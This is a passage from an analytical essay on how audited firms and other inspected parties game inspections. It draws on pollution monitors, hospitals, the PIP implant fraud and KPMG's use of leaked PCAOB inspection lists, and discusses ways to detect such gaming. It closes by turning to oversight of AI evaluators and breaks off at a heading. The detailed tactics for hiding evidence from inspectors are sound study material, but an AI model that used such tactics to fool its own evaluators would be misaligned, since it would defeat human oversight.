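Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, made this argument about exams by comparing them to speed enforcement. If a few police officers hide along a very long road, drivers may decide the risk is small and speed everywhere. If the police announce which stretch they are watching, drivers will at least slow down there. Similarly, pupils who find learning hard may give up on a vague, wide syllabus but study for a test whose contents they know. Keeping the test's contents uncertain works better for pupils who learn easily, because they will study the whole syllabus.

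If police announced speed checks on the same stretch of road every year, the other stretches would stay dangerous. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police with various aims may do best by cracking down intensely but intermittently, at random times. The paper finds support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding. An audit inspector could choose a new group of 79 audits at random each year, so that no client's auditor was exempt for long.

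The argument is hard to apply to audits, though, because the inspector would have to know the threshold quite precisely. If shortcuts really saved $55,000, announcing a group of 79 would deter nobody. The inspector would also have to tell the investors in 21 companies that nobody would check their auditor that year. It would be simpler to add two inspections, since six spread over all 100 audits would give each a 0.06 chance of being inspected.

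### What people do when they know the schedule

Air pollution provides unusually clear evidence because satellites can measure it when the official monitors are off. Many US sites that monitor particle pollution sample the air only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared satellite readings around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

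The air contained 1.6 percent fewer particles on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. The gap disappeared when a site closed, and there was none around sites that sampled every day. The satellite passed only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, on monitored and unmonitored days alike, so its timing should not have created the difference.

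Zou also found one way local governments probably contributed. Cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. The people who responded did reduce pollution, and the monitors measured the air accurately, but the readings were a misleading guide to the other five days. An audit firm that assigns its best staff to the audits likely to be inspected would mislead its inspector in the same way.

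The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one. Daily monitoring would have removed the problem, but it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. The EPA's inspector general more recently found that soot rose by about 9 percent when sites that sample every third day were offline, and by about 4 percent when daily monitors went down (Oil & Gas Watch, *EPA study*, 2026).

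People may also relax once an inspection is over. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that the accident rate of US trucks rose sharply right after a roadside inspection, adding up to 1,803 extra accidents a year. Drivers who had just been inspected were more likely to speed and did less maintenance. Small audit firms are in a similar position, since after a PCAOB inspection they can probably expect a couple of years without another. The PCAOB could make them less sure of this by returning early to a few firms at random.

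### Hospitals and surprise visits

Even a surprise inspection changes what the inspector sees if the work is still going on. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals and visits them without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used 2008 to 2012 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The records came from 1,984 hospitals and covered about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the other weeks.

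Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). To test whether the overall drop could be luck, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the drops from shuffled dates.

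The effect is small, and the confidence intervals come close to zero. If it is real, it amounts to about one fewer death per 830 admissions, and the benefit disappeared after the inspectors left. The researchers found no significant change in infections or the other safety measures they examined. According to Miller in *Under Scrutiny*, they thought the most likely explanation was that staff were generally more alert while being observed.

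All of these visits were unannounced, so the study measures the effect of observation, not of advance notice. Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, tested notice directly by randomly assigning Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators. Their trial has the strongest design of any of these studies, and its result is evidence against assuming that surprise visits always reveal more. Hospitals may not be able to fix much in a few weeks, or may have little they want to hide.

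### Hiding the evidence before a visit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, told its certifier that it filled its implants with NuSil, an approved medical silicone that cost about €35 a litre. PIP actually filled most of them with its own unapproved gel, which was made partly from industrial silicone and cost about €5 a litre. The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a private German company that PIP had chosen.

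TÜV announced its annual visits to the implant maker PIP ten days ahead, according to *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012). Before the visits, workers removed the containers of cheap silicone and prepared a set of documents that did not mention it. Staff discussed the visits only in person to avoid leaving a written record. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that they had "automatically" hidden the materials since 1997. TÜV approved the company again in early 2010.

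The French health regulator, AFSSAPS, visited PIP in March 2010, after a surgeon had complained about ruptured implants and somebody had sent it photographs of the containers. It too had given five days' notice, and its inspectors saw nothing wrong on the first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling the company and found six empty containers of industrial silicone by the outside wall.

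The inspectors already knew from the photographs what to look for, so surprise alone may not explain their success. In AFSSAPS's *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company*, the French authorities doubted that even an unexpected inspection would have worked against such an elaborate fraud. They still recommended more unexpected inspections, and proposed that inspectors always check a manufacturer's raw material purchases against its finished products.

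Checking purchases would probably have been more effective. Mas told police that about three quarters of the implants contained the cheaper gel, so PIP can have bought only about a quarter of the NuSil it would have needed to fill them all. An inspector could have discovered this from the supplier's sales records even after giving PIP months of notice, because clearing the factory floor would not have changed those records.

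The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers such as TÜV to make unannounced visits or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

### How much notice to give

Advance notice has benefits. An inspector who arrives unannounced may find that the partner is abroad and half the team has moved to another client. The inspector also has to wait while someone sets up access to the firm's audit software and fetches any paper files. These delays cost the regulator money and disrupt honest firms as well as dishonest ones.

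Notice is also less dangerous for audits than for factories or hospitals in one respect, because inspectors usually come after the team has issued its report, when it is too late for the firm to neglect the audits they did not select. A firm can also protect the file by locking it early. According to the SEC, KPMG now locks its electronic audit files within two business days of issuing a report.

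One compromise is to give very short notice. Australia made this compulsory for hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, which gives 48 hours as an example of the notice period. That is long enough to rearrange some appointments but leaves less time to fabricate convincing records.

An audit inspector can do better by telling a firm months ahead which weeks it will visit, so that partners keep them free, but not which audits it will review. On the first day it would name the audits and immediately copy the complete files, including any paper binders. It could then allow a few days before the main interviews. The firm would get most of the convenience of notice, but the inspector could identify anything added to the files later. PwC's Humayoun Khan could not have swapped his memo unnoticed if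 the inspectors had already had a copy.

Copying the file does not prevent coaching. KPMG assigned Sweet to help one large audit team prepare for its 2015 inspection. The firm's advice to give the "best first answer" makes sense if an inspector forms an early impression and then reads the file with it in mind. Inspectors could reduce the influence of that first impression by reading the main papers before the first meeting and writing down what they think the team did.

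Inspectors could also question the people who carried out the tests on the same day they announce which audit they will inspect, before anyone has rehearsed. A nervous junior may well get something wrong, so the inspectors should treat the answers as leads and let the team correct them using the locked file.

Random selection also makes coaching less effective. Sweet could tell KPMG partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits. If the inspector picks an audit at random, there is no such reason to pass on, and the partner has to be ready to explain the whole file.

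## Detecting gaming from results, re-checks and informants

Locked files, random selection and short notice make gaming harder, but an inspector also needs a way to detect when a firm has got round them. At KPMG, some of the evidence of gaming came by accident from the inspection results.

### The replacement inspections at KPMG

In its 2016 inspections, the PCAOB had no comments on the general loan-loss allowance at the seven banks whose files KPMG had secretly reworked. It later inspected ten banks as replacements and found loan-loss deficiencies at six of them. According to the SEC, the PCAOB never published the original results, because KPMG reported the leak before the inspection report came out.

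Suppose that none of the seven reworked audits was deficient, so that all six deficient audits were among the ten replacements. There are 12,376 ways to pick six audits out of 17, and 210 of them include only replacements. If reworking made no difference, the probability of this result is therefore 210/12,376, or about 0.017, by Fisher's exact test. Including results at least as lopsided in the other direction raises the probability to about 0.035.

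This is suggestive, but the banks were not assigned to the two groups at random. The PCAOB had picked the seven first, and if it picks the riskiest audits first, the replacements should have been safer, which makes their six deficiencies more striking. But all seven were in KPMG's loan-loss monitoring programme, which may have legitimately improved those audits, and the SEC does not say how many replacements were also in it. The inspectors also knew about the leak by then and may have judged the replacement files more harshly.

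The two sets of findings also differ in scope. The clean result concerned the general allowance, which covers groups of similar loans, while the six deficiencies concerned the whole allowance, including money set aside for particular loans already in trouble. If one of the seven banks had a deficiency in the part for particular loans, the probability rises from 0.017 to 0.08.

Later inspections reduce the worry that the inspectors were unusually severe. The PCAOB's *2019 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2020) lists loan-loss deficiencies in five of ten KPMG audits in the 2017 inspections, and in two of 11 in each of 2018 and 2019. Six out of ten was therefore close to normal for KPMG at the time, unless the inspectors stayed unusually severe for another year.

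Whether seven clean results are suspicious depends on the deficiency rate used for comparison. If each of the seven banks had a 50 percent chance of a deficiency, as in 2017, all seven would pass only once in 128 times. At the 2018 rate, all seven would pass about a quarter of the time, which would be no reason for suspicion.

### Holding some audits back

A regulator could deliberately run a better version of this test. It would draw two random groups from the same firm's finished audits, tell the firm about the first group several weeks ahead, and name the second only on the day it copied the files. The same inspectors would read both groups, if possible without knowing which audits had been announced. If the announced audits did much better, the firm was probably using the notice to improve its files or coach its staff.

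The difficulty is the number of inspections this takes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the deficiency rates in the two groups, and p̄ their average. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 10 and 40 percent, the test would need about 32 audits in each group. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at KPMG in 2025, so detecting very serious gaming would take a full year of inspections at one firm. Telling 10 percent from 20 percent would take about 200 audits in each group.

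The regulator could enlarge the groups by collecting audits over several years or by combining several firms. Combining firms would show whether gaming was common but not which firm was doing it. If the regulator used the result only to decide where to look next, it could also accept more false alarms and use fewer audits.

The test detects only gaming that depends on knowing which audits the inspectors have chosen. Deloitte Canada's auditors backdated signatures before they knew of any inspection, so the backdating would have affected both groups equally.

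### The Big Four's results in 2025

Without such a test, outsiders have to rely on the published rates. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the PCAOB's general counsel's office for 12 years, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the latest rates look too good. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was already falling, but on its earlier trend it would have been 14 to 17 percent in 2025, and it was 8 percent. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent and then to 5 percent. Kramer estimates the odds of luck alone producing that last drop at 1 in 6,000.

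Kramer suspects a softer regulator, not cheating firms. Since early 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer also points to the dates on the four reports, which were all the same a year earlier. In 2026, the reports on KPMG and Deloitte were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The dates may differ because firms contested the draft findings and the board removed some of them.

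The timing of the improvement counts against the idea that the new board produced most of it. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that in September 2025, months before the new chairman took office, the acting chair said early results showed fewer deficiencies and credited the firms' efforts. A week later, EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). For 64 audits, that meant at most six deficient ones, and the final count was three. Unless EY was already counting on winning its disputes, a late intervention could have removed only a few findings, while the total fell by 15.

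Inspectors may still have gone easier on firms in the field during 2025, when Congress was considering abolishing the PCAOB. Enforcement did slow. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. But recording fewer deficiencies is a separate decision, made by different staff.

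Kramer's series also starts at a high point, 26 percent in the 2022 inspections. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Compared with those rates, 8 percent is very good but less astonishing.

Smaller and less influential firms also improved. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38 to 23 percent. Among US firms outside the global networks, it fell from 52 to 18 percent at those the PCAOB inspects every year and from 53 to 32 percent at smaller ones. This makes it less likely that the PCAOB favoured the Big Four, but the same pattern would also appear if it had become more lenient with all US firms.

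The rate for overseas members of the global networks, however, rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent, though the PCAOB inspects many of those firms only every three years, so the sample changes. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions also found more problems than the year before.

The firms' simpler explanation is that they got better. In a statement quoted in *AI* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, EY called its turnaround the "direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and staff, including AI tools. The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), also sees meaningful progress by the firms, but warns that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The PCAOB has not endorsed any explanation, and its chairman said in October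 2026 that it was still working to identify the causes.

### Telling the explanations apart

The individual inspection reports contain more evidence than the headline rates. A change in the mix of risk-based and random selections does not explain the fall in EY's deficiency rate. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) lists 48 risk-based selections, 12 random selections and four by a team that studies special topics, the same numbers as in 2024. Among the risk-based selections, the number of deficient audits fell from 17 to three. Inspectors reviewed revenue about as often in both years, and found deficiencies there in nine of 44 audits in 2024 and one of 42 in 2025.

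KPMG had the same mix in both years, and its deficient risk-based audits fell from 12 to eight. None of the 24 random picks at the two firms was deficient in 2025, but at most two were deficient in 2024, so there was little room for improvement. The sample is also small. Even if 12 percent of the firms' ordinary audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would contain no deficient audits about one time in 20.

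The PCAOB might still have chosen easier audits within the risk-based group, since it keeps its criteria secret.

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better audits | Inspectors applying the old standard also find fewer deficiencies | EY points to its investment; nobody has published such a check |
| Changed selection | Fewer difficult audits in the sample | Same mix of selection methods at EY and KPMG; risk criteria secret |
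| Softer inspection | Some files that failed in 2024 would now pass | Fewer enforcement cases; no published re-reading of old files |
| Gaming | Announced audits do better than those held back | No published comparison |

The PCAOB could test whether its inspections have become more lenient by mixing some files from 2024 in with the new ones, after removing names and dates, and giving them to inspectors who had not seen them. If these inspectors found as many deficiencies in the old files as the original inspectors did, the standard has probably not changed. They would need to work from the papers alone, because interviewing the audit team again would reveal who it was.

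It would take less work to publish how many comment forms the inspectors sent and how many findings the draft and final reports contained. If the number of comment forms fell as steeply as the number of final findings, the change happened before the firms contested anything. If it hardly fell, someone above the inspectors was removing more findings, rightly or wrongly.

Outsiders currently can't see this. When the PCAOB drops a point that a firm objected to, it routinely keeps the firm's comments on that point confidential if the firm asks. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors for the comment forms for any dropped findings.

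None of this would rule out gaming, because an inspector who kept the same standard and selection method would still pass a skilfully altered file.

### Re-checking auditors in Gujarat

A more direct way to check whether measurements are honest is to repeat them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as in financial auditing.

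The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

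Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particle emissions. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. An inspector can look for such a cluster without repeating any measurements, but the cluster does not show which readings are false.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from getting rid of bad auditors. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the benefit went beyond more truthful reports.

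This is much stronger evidence than the replacement inspections at KPMG, because the researchers chose at random which plants joined the new system and had independent measurements to compare with the auditors' reports. But it doesn't show which part of the new system caused the improvement. The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The first two stopped plants from rewarding lenient auditors, while the third meant that a dishonest auditor might get caught. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but its effect is hard to separate from that of auditors learning over the first year that the checks were real.

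A regulator that adopted only the repeat measurements might therefore not get the same results. The PCAOB is in roughly this position, because it checks auditors' work but clients still choose and pay their auditors.

Repeating the work is also harder in financial auditing, because nobody can go back and count the goods that were in a warehouse last December, whereas a technician can return to a chimney the following week. An inspector could still confirm some facts, such as a bank balance or a large customer's debt, with outsiders if the law gave it the power to ask. Many AI evaluations would be easier to repeat if the evaluator had kept a full record.

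### Informants

Several of the largest gaming cases came to light because someone inside the firm spoke up. A KPMG partner became suspicious when Brian Sweet warned her about an inspection, an audit partner at Deloitte Canada reported backdating, and whistleblowers exposed exam cheating at KPMG Netherlands. Each informant could provide direct knowledge of what people did, which deficiency rates don't contain.

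An informant can also expose a scheme that leaves the results looking normal. Statistical tests rely on a difference between groups, and a firm that alters a couple of files a year will not produce a detectable one.

The more people know about a scheme, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each person has a 2 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent with five people and 64 percent with 50. This may be part of why KPMG's leak came to light only once Sweet began warning partners outside the original small group.

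But people do not decide independently, and a practice can become so normal that nobody reports it. KPMG auditors at every rank shared exam answers extensively, yet the SEC found that nobody had reported it to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm began to investigate. Most of those who knew had given or received answers themselves, so a report would have incriminated them and their friends. A lack of hotline reports is therefore poor evidence that a firm has no misconduct.

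Asking people directly may not work either. In December 2018, KPMG sent a written questionnaire about sharing answers. One partner who led an audit team replied "no", despite having received answers seven times and sent them three times within eight months of completing the questionnaire. All the exchanges were with junior members of the partner's own team, who would have had to contradict their boss to tell the truth.

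An inspector can make reporting easier by taking tips itself, so that junior staff do not have to use the firm's hotline. It can also promise leniency to people who report something they took part in. The SEC's settlement required KPMG to review its training on whistleblowing and retaliation, but training is unlikely to reassure someone who expects to lose their career for typing up a false paper.

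Protecting informants only helps if someone other than the culprit knows about the gaming. Heber Maughan was the partner in charge of every listed-company audit at his firm and altered the papers himself, so there may have been nobody else in a position to notice. Inspectors can rely least on tips when the firm or team is small.

### Credit for self-reporting

Firms often learn about gaming before the regulator does, and the prospect of a lower penalty gives them a reason to report it. KPMG reported itself in both the US leak and the UK false-document case, and received credit for doing so both times.

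Self-reporting works better when informants are a real threat. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between confessing and lying, confessing became the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 12 percent. If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of telling the regulator, seven people are enough to pass that threshold. KPMG Netherlands roughly fits this pattern, since it waited for a second whistleblower before correcting its statements to the PCAOB.

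The firm still controls what it reports and when. EY, for example, put off telling the PCAOB about its exam cheating. A regulator can limit this by reducing the discount for self-reporting with each month of delay, and by withholding it if an informant has already come forward. The discount should not be too large, because a firm that expects almost no penalty for confessing has less reason to prevent gaming.

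Nobody knows how many firms have found gaming and kept quiet. The known cases disproportionately involve schemes that included many people or upset somebody, so they are a poor guide to how often two or three loyal colleagues alter a file.

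## Relying on a firm's own quality controls

An inspector who reads 64 of a firm's audits has to guess what the rest are like. The inspector could instead examine the firm's system of quality control, which affects all its audits, and read individual audit files mainly to check that the system works as the firm describes. The PCAOB plans to move toward this approach. The change could make it harder for firms to prepare for an inspection, but the PCAOB would also depend more on what firms report about themselves.

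### What the system contains

From 15 December 2026, the audit firms that the PCAOB oversees must follow a new standard for their quality control systems, QC 1000. A firm starts with a risk assessment, in which it sets objectives, such as staffing every audit with competent people, works out what might stop it from meeting them, and designs a response to each risk. For instance, a firm that has just taken on several banks may have too few auditors who understand loan losses. It could train more auditors or turn down the next bank.

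The firm then monitors whether its responses work, partly by having its own reviewers inspect finished audits. When it finds a deficiency in the system, it has to look for the root cause. Suppose reviewers find that a team never tested a bank's loan-loss estimate. A reminder may be enough if the team forgot, but it won't be if the partner was running three bank audits with the same deadline. Once a year, the firm evaluates the whole system and reports its conclusion to the PCAOB.

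The PCAOB adopted the standard in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September in its *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024). The PCAOB later postponed it by a year. On 9 June 2026, the PCAOB (2026) proposed amendments, saying that some requirements might cost more than necessary. The PCAOB (2026) adopted the amendments on 9 September, and the SEC approved them on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. Firms will probably file their first evaluations in 2027, so nobody yet knows how candid those evaluations will be.

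Some of the amendments weaken the checks on a firm's assessment of itself. The original standard required the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes, but the PCAOB dropped this requirement. A firm that finds a deficiency in an audit now has to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency meant, or could have meant, that an opinion lacked enough evidence or an overall conclusion was wrong. And if one safeguard fails, the firm can take into account others that address the same risk before deciding whether its system is deficient. That is reasonable in principle, but it makes it easier for a firm to conclude that its system is not deficient.

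### The PCAOB's plan

Demetrios Logothetis, who became chairman of the PCAOB in February 2026, had spent 40 years at EY. In April he called changing inspections "our No. 1 priority", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He argued for the change in a June speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. Inspectors would focus mainly on a firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to corroborate what they found. They would keep a baseline of traditional file reviews, and might open more files than before, but would choose them differently.

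The details are still unsettled. In May, the PCAOB set up the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside experts who advise on the redesign. The PCAOB (2026) published discussion papers from the council's July and August meetings, but its board has not approved them. In these papers, PCAOB staff suggest giving each firm a risk rating, which would determine how closely inspectors examine it:

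| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional file reviews, firms inspected every year | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
| Traditional file reviews, firms inspected every three years | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Extra files chosen for their risk | Yes | Yes |
| Relying on the firm's own tests of its controls | Allowed, if inspectors repeat some | Not allowed |

The staff call the traditional reviews "random". EY had 12 random selections in 2025, so a higher-risk firm of its size would face at least twice as many. But the staff also asked the council whether selections should be mainly random or mainly risk-based, and whether independent testing of a firm's controls is necessary.

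The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), published in July, made quality control systems the focus of inspections, with reviews of individual audits to "supplement and reinforce" them. The board approved the final plan on 19 November (PCAOB, *All Updates and News Releases*, 2026). The plan includes an overhaul of inspections to spot audit shortfalls faster, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). The SEC still has to approve the 2027 budget.

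### The case for inspecting the system

Logothetis first argues that the PCAOB draws conclusions about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample of audits, with little direct testing of the firm's quality controls. He is right that this is a weak basis. Even if all 64 audits inspected at a firm had been picked at random, finding three deficient ones would be consistent with a true deficiency rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. But this also supports drawing more of the sample at random, which the PCAOB could do without changing anything else.

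Testing the system has an advantage over reading individual audit files when the evidence covers every audit. An inspector could use a firm's time records to find every partner who worked 80-hour weeks in February, or compare the date of each quality reviewer's approval with the date of the audit report. Reading 64 files would reveal only some of these problems.

His second argument is that audit failures usually have a cause in the firm's system. He told investors that Arthur Andersen's technical experts gave the partner on the Enron audit the correct accounting answer, and the firm let the partner ignore it (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). By asking who had the final say on disputed accounting, an inspector could have spotted the weakness before it ruined an audit.

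Marcum, an audit firm that took on new clients faster than it could handle them, is another example. The SEC and the PCAOB alleged that its quality control was deficient across the firm, which affected supervision, documentation and other parts of its audits. An inspector could have compared the firm's growth with its staffing without reading any audit files.

Logothetis also cites Adelphia, a cable television company, but that case partly counts against the argument. According to the allegations, the auditor's system correctly flagged the audit as risky and assigned a special review partner, but the partner had no real effect on the outcome. An inspector would have had to look at the audit itself to see that the safeguard had failed, because on paper it had worked. All three examples come from failures that were already known, so they don't show how often an inspector would recognise a dangerous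 weakness in advance.

The third argument is that firms should not be able to anticipate where inspectors will look. Logothetis, who has inside knowledge of this, said that large firms identify the risky clients that the PCAOB might inspect and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". Those reviewers can improve a few dozen files, but they can't easily improve every partner's workload or the supervision of every junior. If inspectors tested those things across the firm, much of the preparation would be useless.

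He compared the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes instead of picking 55 planes out of a thousand to inspect. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a plane crash exposes an airline's faulty records, while a bad audit may never come to light if the company stays solvent.

The audit industry supports the plan. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) asks the PCAOB to incorporate firms' quality control systems into its inspections. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that many firms back the change. One of them, RSM, wants inspectors to concentrate on auditors' judgement rather than "documentation formalities". Some documentation rules are probably petty, but the date on a working paper can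 be the only sign that somebody wrote it after the audit.

### The case against

At KPMG, the people in charge of quality control ran the scheme to use the PCAOB's leaked lists, and a real monitoring programme helped conceal it. The programme would probably have impressed an inspector who began with the firm's quality control system in 2016, and the seven reworked bank files would have seemed to confirm that the programme worked.

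Only the later replacement inspections cast doubt on it. The case shows that corroboration is weak evidence if the firm knows which files the inspector will use. It doesn't show that inspecting systems is worse than inspecting files, since KPMG had fooled the file inspectors too.

A second danger is that the firm could influence which audits are selected, even without a leak. Logothetis told investors in April that a firm's own risk assessment would be a "roadmap" to its risky clients. The PCAOB would add its own view and challenge the firm's where they differed. Using the firm's assessment would help inspectors find risks they can't see from outside, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of making selection unpredictable, because the firm writes the assessment.

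Suppose a firm has 100 audits, knows that it did ten of them badly, and lists 30 as risky. If all ten bad audits are on the list and an inspector draws ten audits from it at random, the inspector will find about three bad ones on average. If the firm lists sound audits in their place, the inspector will find none. A random draw of ten from all 100 would find one on average, whatever the firm listed, but it would miss every bad audit about a third of the time. The list is therefore worth using if the firm compiled it honestly, but the inspector can't tell from the list whether it did.

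The risk rating gives firms another reason to make their own quality controls look good. PCAOB staff would base it partly on a firm's annual evaluation and the results of its internal monitoring. A firm with clean results could get fewer random file reviews and have inspectors rely more on its own tests, so a firm that looked hard for problems and reported them could face more scrutiny. The staff would also consider evidence that is harder for the firm to control, such as past PCAOB findings and SEC letters. They have not settled the weights, so it's unclear how strong this incentive would be.

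Firms can now also choose the date of their annual evaluation, which affects when inspectors see it. In the staff's example, the PCAOB stops its inspection work on 31 August. A firm that evaluates itself as of 31 March files the result by 30 May, in time for inspectors to test it that year. A firm that chooses 30 September files by 29 November, so inspectors can use the result only in the next inspection.

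A firm's quality control system can look sound on paper because much of the evidence for it is the firm's own records. PCAOB staff suggest that inspectors test certain "key controls" at every firm, probably including training. But at the firms where staff shared exam answers, an inspector who checked only the training records would have concluded that the control worked.

Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), an advocacy group, objected more broadly in a letter that the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen also signed. It argued that the only way to evaluate a quality control system is to review audits, and pointed out that the largest firms' own inspection programmes do this, typically by picking audits at random. It also argued that Congress intended the PCAOB to review particular audits. That would be a strong legal objection to ending file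 reviews, but the PCAOB says it will not end them. The argument is weaker against reducing their number, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets no minimum.

The letter's point about secrecy is harder to answer, because the PCAOB publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to fix them in time. The more inspectors concentrate on quality control, the more of their findings could stay secret. Logothetis has said that he does not intend to make reports less transparent or move findings into less visible sections. But staff have proposed adding the firm's own published conclusion about its quality control to the public part of the report, where a reader could easily mistake it for the inspectors' opinion. The inspectors' new criticisms of the same system would start out confidential.

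Finally, the present way of choosing and reviewing audits may be working. In May 2026, a PCAOB board member supported more attention to quality control but hesitated to drop the present method entirely without first considering whether it had done the most to improve audits. Deficiency rates have fallen sharply, but nobody has established why, so by changing its method the PCAOB could unknowingly weaken whatever caused the improvement.

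### What would make reliance safe

The arguments for inspecting a firm's quality control system don't justify trusting what the firm reports about it. The PCAOB also needs to select some audit files without using the firm's risk assessment, preferably at random and after the firm has locked them. The staff's proposed minimum of ten files at a large lower-risk firm seems too low. If 20 percent of the firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of ten files would include no deficient ones about 11 percent of the time. With 25 files, this would happen less than 0.5 percent of the time.

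Inspectors should also compare the firm's findings with their own on the same files. Similarly, auditors who want to use the work of a company's internal audit department already test some of that work themselves. The staff's proposal to repeat some of a firm's tests could develop into such a comparison.

Suppose a firm's internal reviewers inspect 200 audits and find ten deficient, or 5 percent. PCAOB inspectors then reread a random 30 of the 190 that passed, without knowing the reviewers' reasons, and find six deficient. If the same 20 percent applies to all 190, the reviewers missed about 38 deficient audits. The true deficiency rate is then about 24 percent, and the firm's monitoring catches only about a fifth of the deficient audits. If the inspectors found no deficiencies in the 30, up to about 10 percent of the audits that passed could still plausibly be deficient.

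The firm would have to hand over its internal findings before learning which files the inspectors had selected. Otherwise, it could revise the findings to match what it expected the inspectors to find. Inspectors should also read some audits that the firm's reviewers did not cover, since Aobdia and Petacchi's results suggest that the reviewed audits may be better than the others.

The PCAOB could then base part of a firm's risk rating on how closely the firm's findings match the inspectors' findings, not on how few problems the firm reports. A firm that found deficiencies in 20 percent of its audits, and whose findings the inspectors confirmed, would deserve more trust than one that reported deficiencies in 2 percent when the inspectors found them in 20 percent. This would give firms a reason to monitor their audits more strictly.

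Agreement would still not prove that the audits were good, because the same backdated paper can fool both sets of reviewers.

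## Where an AI evaluator could game an inspection

No regulator yet inspects the evaluators of the most capable ("frontier") AI models the way the PCAOB inspects audit firms, so these evaluators have had no inspection to game. But governments and AI developers are quickly creating demand for outside audits, and they have mostly not decided who will check the auditors.

### Who audits AI developers now

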